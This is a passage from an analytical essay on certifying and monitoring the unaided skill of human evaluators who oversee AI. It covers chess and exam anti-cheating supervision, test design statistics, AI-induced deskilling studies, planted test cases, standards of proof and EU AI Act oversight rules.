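All this takes many people, and FIDE wants one trained official for every 50 players at its main events. At the lowest level, organisers need only one item from a list of equipment that includes hand-held metal detectors and cameras, and FIDE encourages random checks but doesn't require them. When the measures took effect, they were compulsory only for FIDE's world events and other events it funds. Supervision of in-person games can therefore vary widely, so an evaluator's certificate would need to record how strictly the examiners supervised the test.

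Supervising a test of evaluators is easier than supervising a chess game, because the test has no audience or live broadcast and a little undetected cheating does less damage. One engine move can decide a game, but an evaluator who is right 75% of the time and copies five answers out of 100 from a perfect AI raises their expected score by only 1.25 points.

### Supervision through a camera

Organisers don't control the room when players compete online, so FIDE lets arbiters ask players at any time to show their surroundings and the list of programs running on their computer. FIDE's *Instructions for Players* for an online team event required each player to keep a camera and microphone on, share their screen and stay in view for the whole game. The stricter version added a second camera.

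Screen sharing reveals a chess engine running on the same computer but not a second device, so the cameras have to cover the room and the microphone has to pick up a helper's voice. FIDE allows only the chief arbiter and the people who judge cheating cases to access any recordings, and organisers must delete them after a year unless a case is open.

Chess.com went further in September 2025, when it made its own monitoring program, Proctor, compulsory in prize events. Proctor shows staff the views from front and back cameras, the player's audio and desktop, and every running application. *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events* (Korley, 2025) reports that account closures in these events fell by half. Staff closed six accounts for violations they identified while players were using Proctor, mostly impersonation or help from a person nearby. They had seen one case of engine use under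 Proctor since June, before it became compulsory.

A fall in closures could mean less cheating or less success in catching it. Better evidence comes from Korley, who works for Chess.com and says that the unexplained strong performances that used to require long investigations have nearly vanished from prize events. This suggests that heavy engine use fell, but it doesn't show whether players still get help with a move or two, which would not have produced such performances. Some cheating may also have moved to games without prizes. Chess.com's *Fair Play Update* (2025) counts 24 closures of titled players' accounts in September, most for ordinary games without prizes, although Korley attributes the higher number there to staff having more time to review those games.

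### Examinations and job interviews

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has 257,900 members and more than 500,000 students according to The Accountant, introduced remotely supervised exams during the pandemic. After a review, it moved most exams back to test centres from March 2026. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) reports that the ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, thought cheating methods had outpaced the available safeguards. Candidates can still sit an exam remotely for medical reasons or where there is no test centre.

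The change burdens honest candidates. In PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*, students complained that Northern Ireland had only one exam centre and that Devon and Cornwall had none. One student faced a 280-mile round trip. An employer with evaluators in dozens of countries would have the same difficulty.

A small experiment supports ACCA's doubts about remote supervision, at least when software does the monitoring. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues at the University of Twente had 30 computer science students take a remotely monitored test and asked six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, and a person who checked the recordings caught one. With only six cheaters, the software's true detection rate could have been as high as 39%, and these students knew more about computers than most. Even so, a clean report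 from such software is weak evidence that nobody cheated.

Human interviewers may not notice AI help either. In 2024 the practice-interview company interviewing.io had job candidates secretly use ChatGPT in 32 mock programming interviews. None of the interviewers reported suspecting it. Candidates passed 73% of interviews that used well-known questions and 67% of those with slightly altered ones, but only 25% of those with questions written for the experiment. The new questions lowered the pass rate because the ChatGPT of early 2024 could not answer them well, but current models are far better at programming.

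The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024, an international standard for organisations that certify people, sets out what else a credible test needs. The certifier must base the test on an analysis of the job, confirm each candidate's identity, have an invigilator or examiner present, keep unauthorised aids out and check the results for signs of cheating. Whoever decides on a certificate must not have trained or examined the candidate. Certificates need renewal, and candidates can appeal. A company that both trains and certifies evaluators would have to show that its interest in filling jobs doesn't affect the results.

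The standard does not prescribe a pass mark or a number of questions. Certifiers have to work those out for each job.

### Choosing the number of items and the pass mark

Suppose an employer wants to accept evaluators who grade 90% of items correctly and reject those who grade 75% correctly. It gives each candidate 100 supervised items and requires 84 right answers. If a candidate has the same chance *p* of getting each item right, and the items are independent, the chance of passing is

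Σ C(100, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(100 − *k*), summed from *k* = 84 to 100.

Here *k* is the number of right answers, and C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 100. The table gives the results for this test and for a test of 30 items.

| Test | Passes if right 90% of the time | Passes if right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 84 needed | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| 30 items, 25 needed | 92.7% | 20.3% |
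| 30 items, 26 needed | 82.5% | 9.8% |
| 30 items, 27 needed | 64.7% | 3.7% |

On the long test, weak candidates pass about once in 48 attempts, and strong candidates fail about as often. With 30 items, raising the pass mark keeps out more weak candidates but also fails more strong ones, and no pass mark brings both error rates below 17%.

The difference matters more when strong candidates are scarce. If only one candidate in five is strong, meaning right 90% of the time, and the rest are right 75% of the time, 92% of those who pass the long test are strong. For a 30-item test with a pass mark of 25, the figure is 53%. Retakes make a short test even less reliable. A weak candidate who takes five different versions has a 10% chance of passing the long test at least once, but a 68% chance of passing the 30-item test.

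Real candidates have a range of skill levels, not just two. Someone who is right 80% of the time would pass the long test 19% of the time, and someone who is right 85% of the time would pass it 67% of the time. For people near the pass mark, the result is largely luck. Item response theory can show how precisely a given set of items measures them.

Errors in the answer key also cause good candidates to fail. Suppose the items are yes-or-no judgments and the key is wrong on 5% of them. A candidate who is right 90% of the time will agree with the key on about 86% of items, and their chance of passing falls from 98% to 77%. Each item should also come from a separate piece of work, because ten questions about one legal brief measure a candidate's skill less well than one question about each of ten briefs.

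The long test is expensive, but not prohibitively so. If a brief takes six minutes to grade, the test takes ten hours. At Mercor's top rate of $150 an hour, that costs the employer $1,500 per candidate, plus the cost of a room and an invigilator.

### Skill at the test and skill at work

Passing a supervised test doesn't establish how a candidate will work afterwards. People may be more careful when watched, or they may do worse in an artificial setting. *The "Laboratory" Effect* (Gur et al., 2008) found that radiologists read mammograms better in the clinic than in a laboratory.

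Rare errors are a more predictable problem. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If half the briefs in a supervised test contain an error but only one in 100 does at work, an employer relying on the test score may greatly overestimate what share of errors the evaluator will catch at work.

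Unaided skill may also fade if a person regularly works with AI. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on.

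The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with examinations without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

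The comparison was not randomised, however, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether the doctors were hurrying. About two-thirds of the fall came from five of the 19 doctors. The centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which would also happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

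*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises another criticism, that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with two secondary measures that did not fall significantly. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the average number of adenomas found per examination did fall by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, though the study was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, but doctors found only about six per 100 examinations.

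A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth in the bowel) at least 5 mm across.

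| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. But the inexperienced doctors gained practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them did few examinations in the last phase. The AI did not help the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it.

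The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Many overseers are in the Polish doctors' position, because they use AI for some tasks while an employer relies on their own judgement for others. If the effect is temporary, an examiner should test them during an ordinary working period, not after a month of practice without AI.

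Short experiments can detect a drop in performance but not how long it lasts. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had AI help with arithmetic or reading for 10–15 minutes then did worse without it, and gave up more often, than people who never had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles also did worse once it was gone, though they may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with.

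*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) distinguishes how much AI helps an evaluator now from how AI use affects the evaluator's own skill. If an evaluator grades 92% of items correctly with AI and 84% without it, the eight-point difference measures the current help, and it could be just as large for someone who had never used AI before. To find out whether AI use has weakened the evaluator's skill, researchers would have to compare the evaluator's later unaided work on new items with that of similar people who had practised without AI. Trattner cites a four-week study of people checking claims in which accuracy on new items, measured just after they had used AI, fell over the weeks, but the study had no comparison group working without AI.

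An occasional retest will often miss a moderate decline. An evaluator whose accuracy has slipped from 90% to 84%, a drop as large as the one in the Polish study, would still pass the 100-item test 57% of the time. Comparing the new score with the old one helps a little, but luck affects both scores. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as generating a hypothesis rather than settling the question.

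### Planted cases in ordinary work

Employers can measure what people do between tests by planting unannounced cases in their ordinary work. Airports do this with threat image projection. The X-ray machine's software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, then records whether the screener reports it. The screener is then told immediately that the threat was artificial.

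The machine does this throughout the working day, so airports can use the results to check whether training helps on the job. *Adaptive Computer-Based Training Increases on the Job Performance of X-Ray Screeners* (Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter, 2007) reports that screeners trained with a program that adapted to their weaknesses became better at finding the projected threats, while those without this training did not.

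But a planted image tests only how well a screener reads images. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons and explosives through United States airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts tested the whole checkpoint, including body scans and searches by hand. Similarly, if an employer plants short, tidy examples among an evaluator's legal briefs, a good score on them may be weak evidence of how the evaluator handles a 40-page brief.

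Breast screening in the United Kingdom uses a related method called PERFORMS. Readers of mammograms regularly examine sets of 60 difficult cases with known outcomes, and the organisers compare each reader's results with those of the others. Readers know that they are taking a test, so these are not planted cases. The advantage is that everyone reads the same cases, including cancers that an individual would rarely see in ordinary work.

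Chen, Taib and colleagues (2023) tested an AI system on two of these sets in *Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm Using the Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening Scheme*. The 552 human readers caught 90% of the cancers on average and correctly cleared 76% of the other cases. With its threshold set to match them, the AI caught 91% and cleared 77%. A reader who secretly copied this AI's answers would therefore have looked like an average human reader.

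Companies that buy labelled data use planted cases called gold questions, whose answers are already known, and remove workers who get too many of them wrong. If one answer dominates the gold questions, workers can learn to favour it in the rest of their work. *Ensuring Quality in Crowdsourced Search Relevance Evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment that varied the mix of right answers among the gold questions given to workers who were judging search results. Workers were most accurate when each possible answer came up equally often.

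### Which cases reveal hidden help

An evaluator working at home can consult a chatbot about any brief, which an airport screener can't easily do about a bag on the belt. For the evaluator, a planted case therefore measures the accuracy of the grade, whether the evaluator, an AI or both produced it. That is useful if the employer wants only accurate grades, but it reveals the evaluator's unaided skill only if the AI they could consult gets the case wrong.

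Suppose an evaluator gets planted cases right with probability *p* when working alone, and an AI gets them right with probability *q*. If the evaluator copies the AI on a fraction *f* of the cases, their expected score is

(1 − *f*)*p* + *fq*.

Suppose an evaluator is right 80% of the time alone and copies half of their answers from an AI. If the AI is right on 90% of the planted cases, copying raises the evaluator's expected score to 85%, so the employer would be rewarding hidden help. If the AI is also right on 80%, the expected score stays the same. But if the employer plants only cases that the AI gets wrong, the expected score falls to 40%.

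The number of planted cases needed for the average copier's score to fall *z* standard deviations below an honest evaluator's is

*n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*) / (*f*²(*p* − *q*)²).

The table uses *p* = 0.8. Its right-hand columns are for an evaluator who consults a different AI from the one the employer used to choose the cases. By the rough estimate in the first section, the second AI would share about 60% of the first one's mistakes, so it would be right on about 40% of the cases.

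| Share copied | Same AI, *z* = 2.5 | Same AI, *z* = 5 | Different AI, *z* = 2.5 | Different AI, *z* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| 20% | 39 | 156 | 156 | 625 |

If an evaluator grades 1,000 items a month and 5% of them are planted, the employer gets 50 results a month. It would notice someone copying half their answers from any AI within a month or two. Someone copying a fifth of their answers from a different AI would take about three months to fall 2.5 standard deviations and about a year to fall five. This method needs far fewer planted items than the thousands of items needed when the employer counts agreement with an AI.

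Cases that mislead an AI may also mislead honest people, so the employer has to try them on supervised evaluators first. Even then, a low score doesn't prove copying. How the employer should treat a low score depends on who has to prove what.

The supply of usable cases shrinks as AI models improve. Suppose an employer has 200 cases that current models get wrong, and each new generation solves 30% of those that remain. After four generations, about 48 are left (0.7⁴ × 200). The employer also has to check the collection against every major model, because a case that one model now solves no longer exposes people who use that model.

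The remaining cases are also likely to become less reliable. If an AI still disagrees with the answer key after several generations, the key may be wrong or experts may reasonably differ on the question, so an evaluator who agrees with the AI may be right. Experts would have to review these cases repeatedly and write new ones that the best models get wrong but a competent person reliably gets right. In fields where no such cases remain, planted cases can still show whether the submitted grades are accurate, but only a supervised test can measure the evaluator's own skill.

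## Setting the burden of proof and the threshold for overseers

A chess federation normally has to prove that a player cheated before banning them. A certifier instead decides whether an employer can rely on a person's skill. It can ask the candidate to demonstrate that skill, and refuse a certificate if the candidate doesn't. If a lawyer fails a supervised grading test, the certifier does not need to find out whether the lawyer never knew enough law or has lost the habit of judging briefs alone.

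This works because people can demonstrate skill on demand, even though they can't prove that they worked without help in the past. A lawyer can't prove that she wrote last April's briefs without a chatbot, just as an honest chess player can't prove that he had no hidden phone. An employer that demands such proof before renewing a contract, even as part of a certification process, is accusing the worker of hiding AI use.

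### Who should carry the burden

Safety is the main reason to put the burden of proof on the candidate. If someone is wrongly certified to approve the actions of an AI agent that can change hospital records, patients bear much of the harm, and they never agreed to the risk. Medicine already does this by requiring graduates to show their competence in examinations.

The candidate also has better access to the evidence than the employer does. An evaluator can grade 100 briefs in front of an examiner in about ten hours. To prove from ordinary work that the same evaluator lacked skill, an employer might need to plant test cases for months, and would learn little from any that an AI gets right.

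The 100-item test, however, costs about $1,500 in pay at Mercor's top rate. If candidates had to take it unpaid and travel to a test centre, many skilled people in poorer countries would drop out. The draft new edition of the certification standard ISO/IEC 17024 forbids certifiers to restrict access through "undue financial or other limiting conditions" (ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025)). The employer has good reason to pay for the test, because it wants the assurance.

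A ban on devices can exclude a blind lawyer who uses a screen reader, and a tight time limit may measure reading speed more than judgement. The draft standard's definition of fairness covers people with disabilities. Examiners therefore have to distinguish tools that give a person access to the brief from tools that evaluate it. Some software now does both, so the test centre may have to provide a machine with only the access functions switched on.

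A further objection is that someone might refuse such a test because of privacy concerns, which have nothing to do with skill. In a 2017 booklet, ETS, an American testing organisation, lists biometric data among the evidence it may compare when it doubts a teacher-licensing score. ETS also warns that it may release test records to government agencies, including those that enforce immigration law.

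Most of these objections concern who pays for the test and how examiners run it, and a careful certifier can answer them. They are stronger when a certificate is the only way into an occupation, because refusing someone a certificate then harms them as much as a ban would. They are also stronger once a person has passed. A certifier who wants to question that result should either have a reason or retest everyone on the same schedule.

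### Different decisions need different evidence

The United States Medical Licensing Examination keeps doubts about a score separate from findings of misconduct. After an investigation raised concerns about the passing results of a group of examinees, the programme withdrew each result that it had a "good faith basis for questioning" (USMLE, 2024). It stated that such a doubt does not necessarily imply misconduct, or that the person knew of any. Examinees had 15 days to choose a free retest or ask for reconsideration.

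Under the separate procedure for misconduct in USMLE (2025), a committee has to find that misconduct was more likely than not, unless staff have direct evidence such as a video. The finding goes permanently on the person's transcript, and the programme may also inform medical schools and current employers.

The separation is sensible, but the first procedure can still punish people. Examinees who did not reply within 15 days, or who failed the retest, faced a three-year suspension from all licensing examinations. An honest doctor who had forgotten material since passing could be suspended for three years without anyone alleging misconduct.

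Some testing rules set a standard between those two. *§ 344-b. Due process*, part of New York's Education Law, lets a test agency cancel a suspect score only on "substantial evidence", which American courts generally treat as less than "more likely than not". ETS uses the same phrase. Both provide for a free retest or a refund, and in New York a test taker who scores higher on the retest keeps that score.

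| Decision | Standard | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a first certificate | The candidate has not passed | Examiners generally |
| Withdraw a pass and offer a retest | Good faith basis for doubt | USMLE |
| Cancel a score | Substantial evidence | *§ 344-b. Due process*, ETS |
| Record misconduct | More likely than not | USMLE |
| Ban a player for cheating | Comfortable satisfaction | FIDE |

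The standard of proof should be higher when a mistake would do more harm and be harder to undo. A skilled evaluator who has to take an unnecessary retest loses a day or two and will probably pass. If a company wrongly calls an evaluator a fraud, the evaluator may lose work elsewhere, and no later test score can show that the accusation was false.

"More likely than not" is too weak a standard for accusing evaluators of fraud. If a third of evaluators use AI against the rules, the odds that any one of them does are 1 to 2 before any evidence is considered. Evidence then meets this standard if it is more than twice as likely to come from someone who uses AI as from someone who doesn't. Almost half of the people who only just meet the standard would be innocent.

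### What a threshold of 1 in 2,000 means

Suppose an employer screens 3,000 evaluators, of whom 1,000 use AI against the rules, and sets the threshold at a z-score of about 3.3, which one honest person in 2,000 reaches. The employer expects to flag one of the 2,000 honest evaluators. If all 1,000 AI users reach the threshold too, the odds that a flagged person used AI are 1,000 to 1. If only a tenth of them do, the odds are 100 to 1, which barely meets FIDE's range for comfortable satisfaction.

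The same threshold would be far too low for chess played in person.

| Share who use forbidden help | Odds if the test catches every user | Odds if it catches a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One in three | 1,000 to 1 for guilt | 100 to 1 for guilt |
| 10% | 222 to 1 for guilt | 22 to 1 for guilt |
| 2% | 41 to 1 for guilt | 4 to 1 for guilt |
| 1 in 10,000 (chess in person) | 5 to 1 for innocence | 50 to 1 for innocence |

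The one-in-three figure comes from the small 2023 study of crowd workers by Veselovsky and colleagues, who warned that the result might not apply to tasks less suited to language models. Nobody has measured the rate among lawyers or doctors who grade AI answers. If that rate is closer to 2%, an employer who relies on the first row of the table will greatly overstate the case against a flagged person.

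Using base rates can also be unfair to individuals. In the drone survey by Xu and Malkin, the detection rules flagged 84% of participants on Mechanical Turk and 8% on Prolific. If those were the true rates of AI use, reaching odds of 99 to 1 that a participant used AI would take evidence 19 times as likely to come from an AI user as from a non-user on the first site, and about 1,140 times as likely on the second. Two people with identical work could get opposite verdicts because of where they found the job. An employer can reasonably use such rates to decide where to look, but it should have strong evidence about the individual before alleging fraud, however common cheating is on the platform.

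Successful enforcement also lowers the base rate. Suppose the employer screens everyone monthly, and each time catches and dismisses a tenth of the remaining AI users. In the first month it flags 100 users and one honest person. By the twelfth month only about 314 users are left, so it flags about 31 of them and still about one honest person. The odds that a flagged person used AI have fallen from 100 to 1 to about 31 to 1, although the test and the threshold are the same. An employer who never updates the base rate will become overconfident that the people it flags used AI.

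### The cost of each mistake

These odds concern whether someone cheated. A certifier needs the odds that a candidate is skilled, and has to weigh two mistakes against each other. It should certify a candidate when

odds that the candidate is skilled > cost of certifying an unskilled person / cost of rejecting a skilled one.

In the earlier example of a 100-item supervised test, strong candidates answer 90% of items correctly, weak ones answer 75% correctly, and one candidate in five is strong. A right answer is 0.90/0.75 = 1.2 times as likely from a strong candidate as from a weak one, and a wrong answer is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4 times as likely. Each additional right answer replaces a wrong one, so it multiplies the odds that the candidate is strong by 1.2/0.4 = 3. The best pass mark is the lowest score at which those odds exceed the ratio of the harm from passing a weak candidate to the harm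 from failing a strong one.

| Cost of certifying a weak candidate, relative to rejecting a strong one | Best pass mark | Strong candidates rejected, per 1,000 tested | Weak candidates certified, per 1,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 83 | 2 | 30 |
| Equal | 85 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 times | 87 | 25 | 2 |
| 100 times | 89 | 59 | Fewer than 1 |

Treating one kind of mistake as ten times as serious moves the pass mark by only two answers, so a certifier can choose a reasonable mark from a rough idea of how serious each kind is. The two answers still matter to candidates near the mark, because raising it from 85 to 87 triples the number of strong candidates who fail.

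An employer could estimate the ratio from the work itself. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 items, and a strong reviewer catches 80 of them while a weak one catches 40, so the weak reviewer misses 40 more. Replacing a rejected strong candidate requires testing five people on average, which costs about $7,500. If each missed error costs $20, the weak reviewer does $800 of extra damage, so the ratio is about one-tenth and the best mark is 83. At $2,000 per missed error, the extra damage rises to $80,000, the ratio to about 11 and the best mark to 87.

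These sums leave out the rejected candidate's lost income, which an employer has little reason to count but a fair certifier should. They also cover only 1,000 items, and a weak reviewer may grade many more before anyone notices.

Mistakenly removing a working overseer usually does more harm than mistakenly rejecting an applicant, because the employer loses experience and the overseer loses an income they already depend on. But the employer can order a retest first. A $1,500 retest is worthwhile if it has more than about a 2% chance of preventing the $80,000 loss. So where errors are expensive, even slight doubt about someone's skill can justify a retest, but an accusation requires much stronger evidence.

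### What the law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively (Article 14, reproduced in a guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, 2025). Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

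Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people by features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If both people consulted the same AI, their checks would not really be separate.

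None of these duties applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amending law has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The same law weakened a broader duty on staff knowledge. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff have enough AI literacy, only to support its development.

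Neither article defines "necessary competence" or requires a test of unaided skill. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the methods regulators can choose from, which range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an overseer attended a course, but an overseer who accepts every AI output could still pass.

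A draft European standard on human oversight may narrow the gap. The version listed in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Germany's standards institute, DIN, has a clause on testing for automation bias. Its table of contents gives reviewer competency a separate heading only for remote biometric identification, along with mechanisms to keep reviewers independent. According to DIN's timetable, public consultation closed on 7 October 2026.

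AESIA's non-binding guide comes closer to a test of skill. It recommends a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable insulin dose, to see whether the doctor notices. It also recommends evaluating overseers after training. AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because they could cause harm in live use. This restriction makes them safer than planted cases, but they reveal less about how people behave when they don't expect a test.

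The AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems in use, so they also seem to leave out the lawyer who grades briefs for a model in development. The new edition of ISO/IEC 17024, *Conformity assessment* (2026), could apply to a body that certified such lawyers, but it defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills "to achieve intended results". Someone who gets those results only with a chatbot might therefore qualify unless the certification scheme specifies unaided work.

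### What suppliers disclose

Companies that supply graders to AI developers publish much less about their decisions than examination boards do. Some of Mercor's and Outlier's checks are public, but no major supplier or developer seems to publish the standard of proof it applies before removing a grader for AI use, its rate of mistaken removals or a full appeal procedure. By contrast, when the chairs of the ICML conference penalised peer reviewers, they published their detection method and an estimate of its false-alarm risk.

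If Mercor were a certifier under the draft ISO/IEC standard, it would have to validate the results of its AI interviews with subject experts and show that they were reliable and fair. A company that only hires contractors has no such duty under the standard.

### A procedure for evaluators

An employer could combine the chess methods with the examination boards' rules, starting with screening. Because a flag at this stage leads only to a private inquiry, the threshold can be less strict than 1 in 2,000. Suppose AI users' scores form a bell curve with the same spread as honest evaluators' scores, and a tenth of AI users reach that stricter threshold. Lowering it to a z-score of 2.5 would flag about 312 of the 1,000 AI users and 12 of the 2,000 honest evaluators. Nearly 700 AI users would still go unnoticed, so the employer should also retest some people at random. Random selection also means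 that an invitation to a retest implies no suspicion.

The inquiry should be confidential, and the evaluator needs to know the evidence. New York's law entitles the person under investigation to a complete summary of the information behind the decision, an explanation of the procedure and possible consequences, and up to 15 working days to respond. It also bars the test agency from releasing confidential information to score recipients during the investigation without that person's permission. Disclosure is harder for an employer that relies on planted cases, since it can't reuse a case it has revealed. It could keep a separate set of cases for inquiries, at extra expense.

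Investigators should not treat every breach of the rules as evidence of cheating. FIDE lets officials penalise a player whose camera or screen sharing fails, but it does not assume cheating from that failure alone. The employer can stop using disputed grades during the inquiry, but also stopping the evaluator's pay would penalise them before the inquiry has reached a decision.

A supervised retest then measures current skill. It can't establish who produced the earlier grades, and a skilled evaluator who copied from an AI will usually pass. If the employer needs unaided human grades, it has to have the disputed batch regraded, whatever the retest result. The retest can also fail competent people whose skill is close to the pass mark. Delay adds to the harm. In the medical examination case, USMLE (2024) offered the affected examinees annual retests at a limited number of test centres. For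 a contractor paid by the hour, waiting months for a retest would be close to dismissal.

People who did not run the inquiry should then make the decision and give their reasons in writing. They should state whether the evaluator failed to show unaided skill or broke a rule on AI use, because the second finding needs much stronger evidence. *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons* (Anastasopoulos, 2026) lists independent decision-makers and a ban on decisions made by AI alone among the revised standard's main expectations.

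ETS also has panels review scores, and it reports a score if even one panel member finds no substantial evidence against it. Requiring unanimity reduces wrongful cancellations, but the members all read the same file, so it reduces them less than it would if their errors were independent. The members are also ETS employees, and an employer's own panel would have a similar conflict of interest. A company short of graders might be too lenient, and one under pressure from a client might be too harsh.

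The last step is an appeal to someone outside the company. Existing appeal rights are often narrow. In the medical examination's misconduct procedure, an appellant has ten days to name a rule that the committee broke, and arguing that the committee got the facts wrong is not enough. There is no appeal if staff have direct evidence, which can be one invigilator's statement. The 2017 ETS booklet offers outside arbitration, usually at ETS's expense, but only to people tested in the United States and its territories. The arbitrator sees no new evidence.

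An evaluator in Kenya would need the same right as one in California, and a chance to submit a new analysis of the grades. Appeals also need to be quick. Misconduct findings in the medical examination take effect while an appeal is pending. If the appeal succeeds, the programme removes the note from the transcript and informs everyone who received it. A contractor could clear their name in the same way, but would not be paid for work lost in the meantime unless the employer agreed to it.
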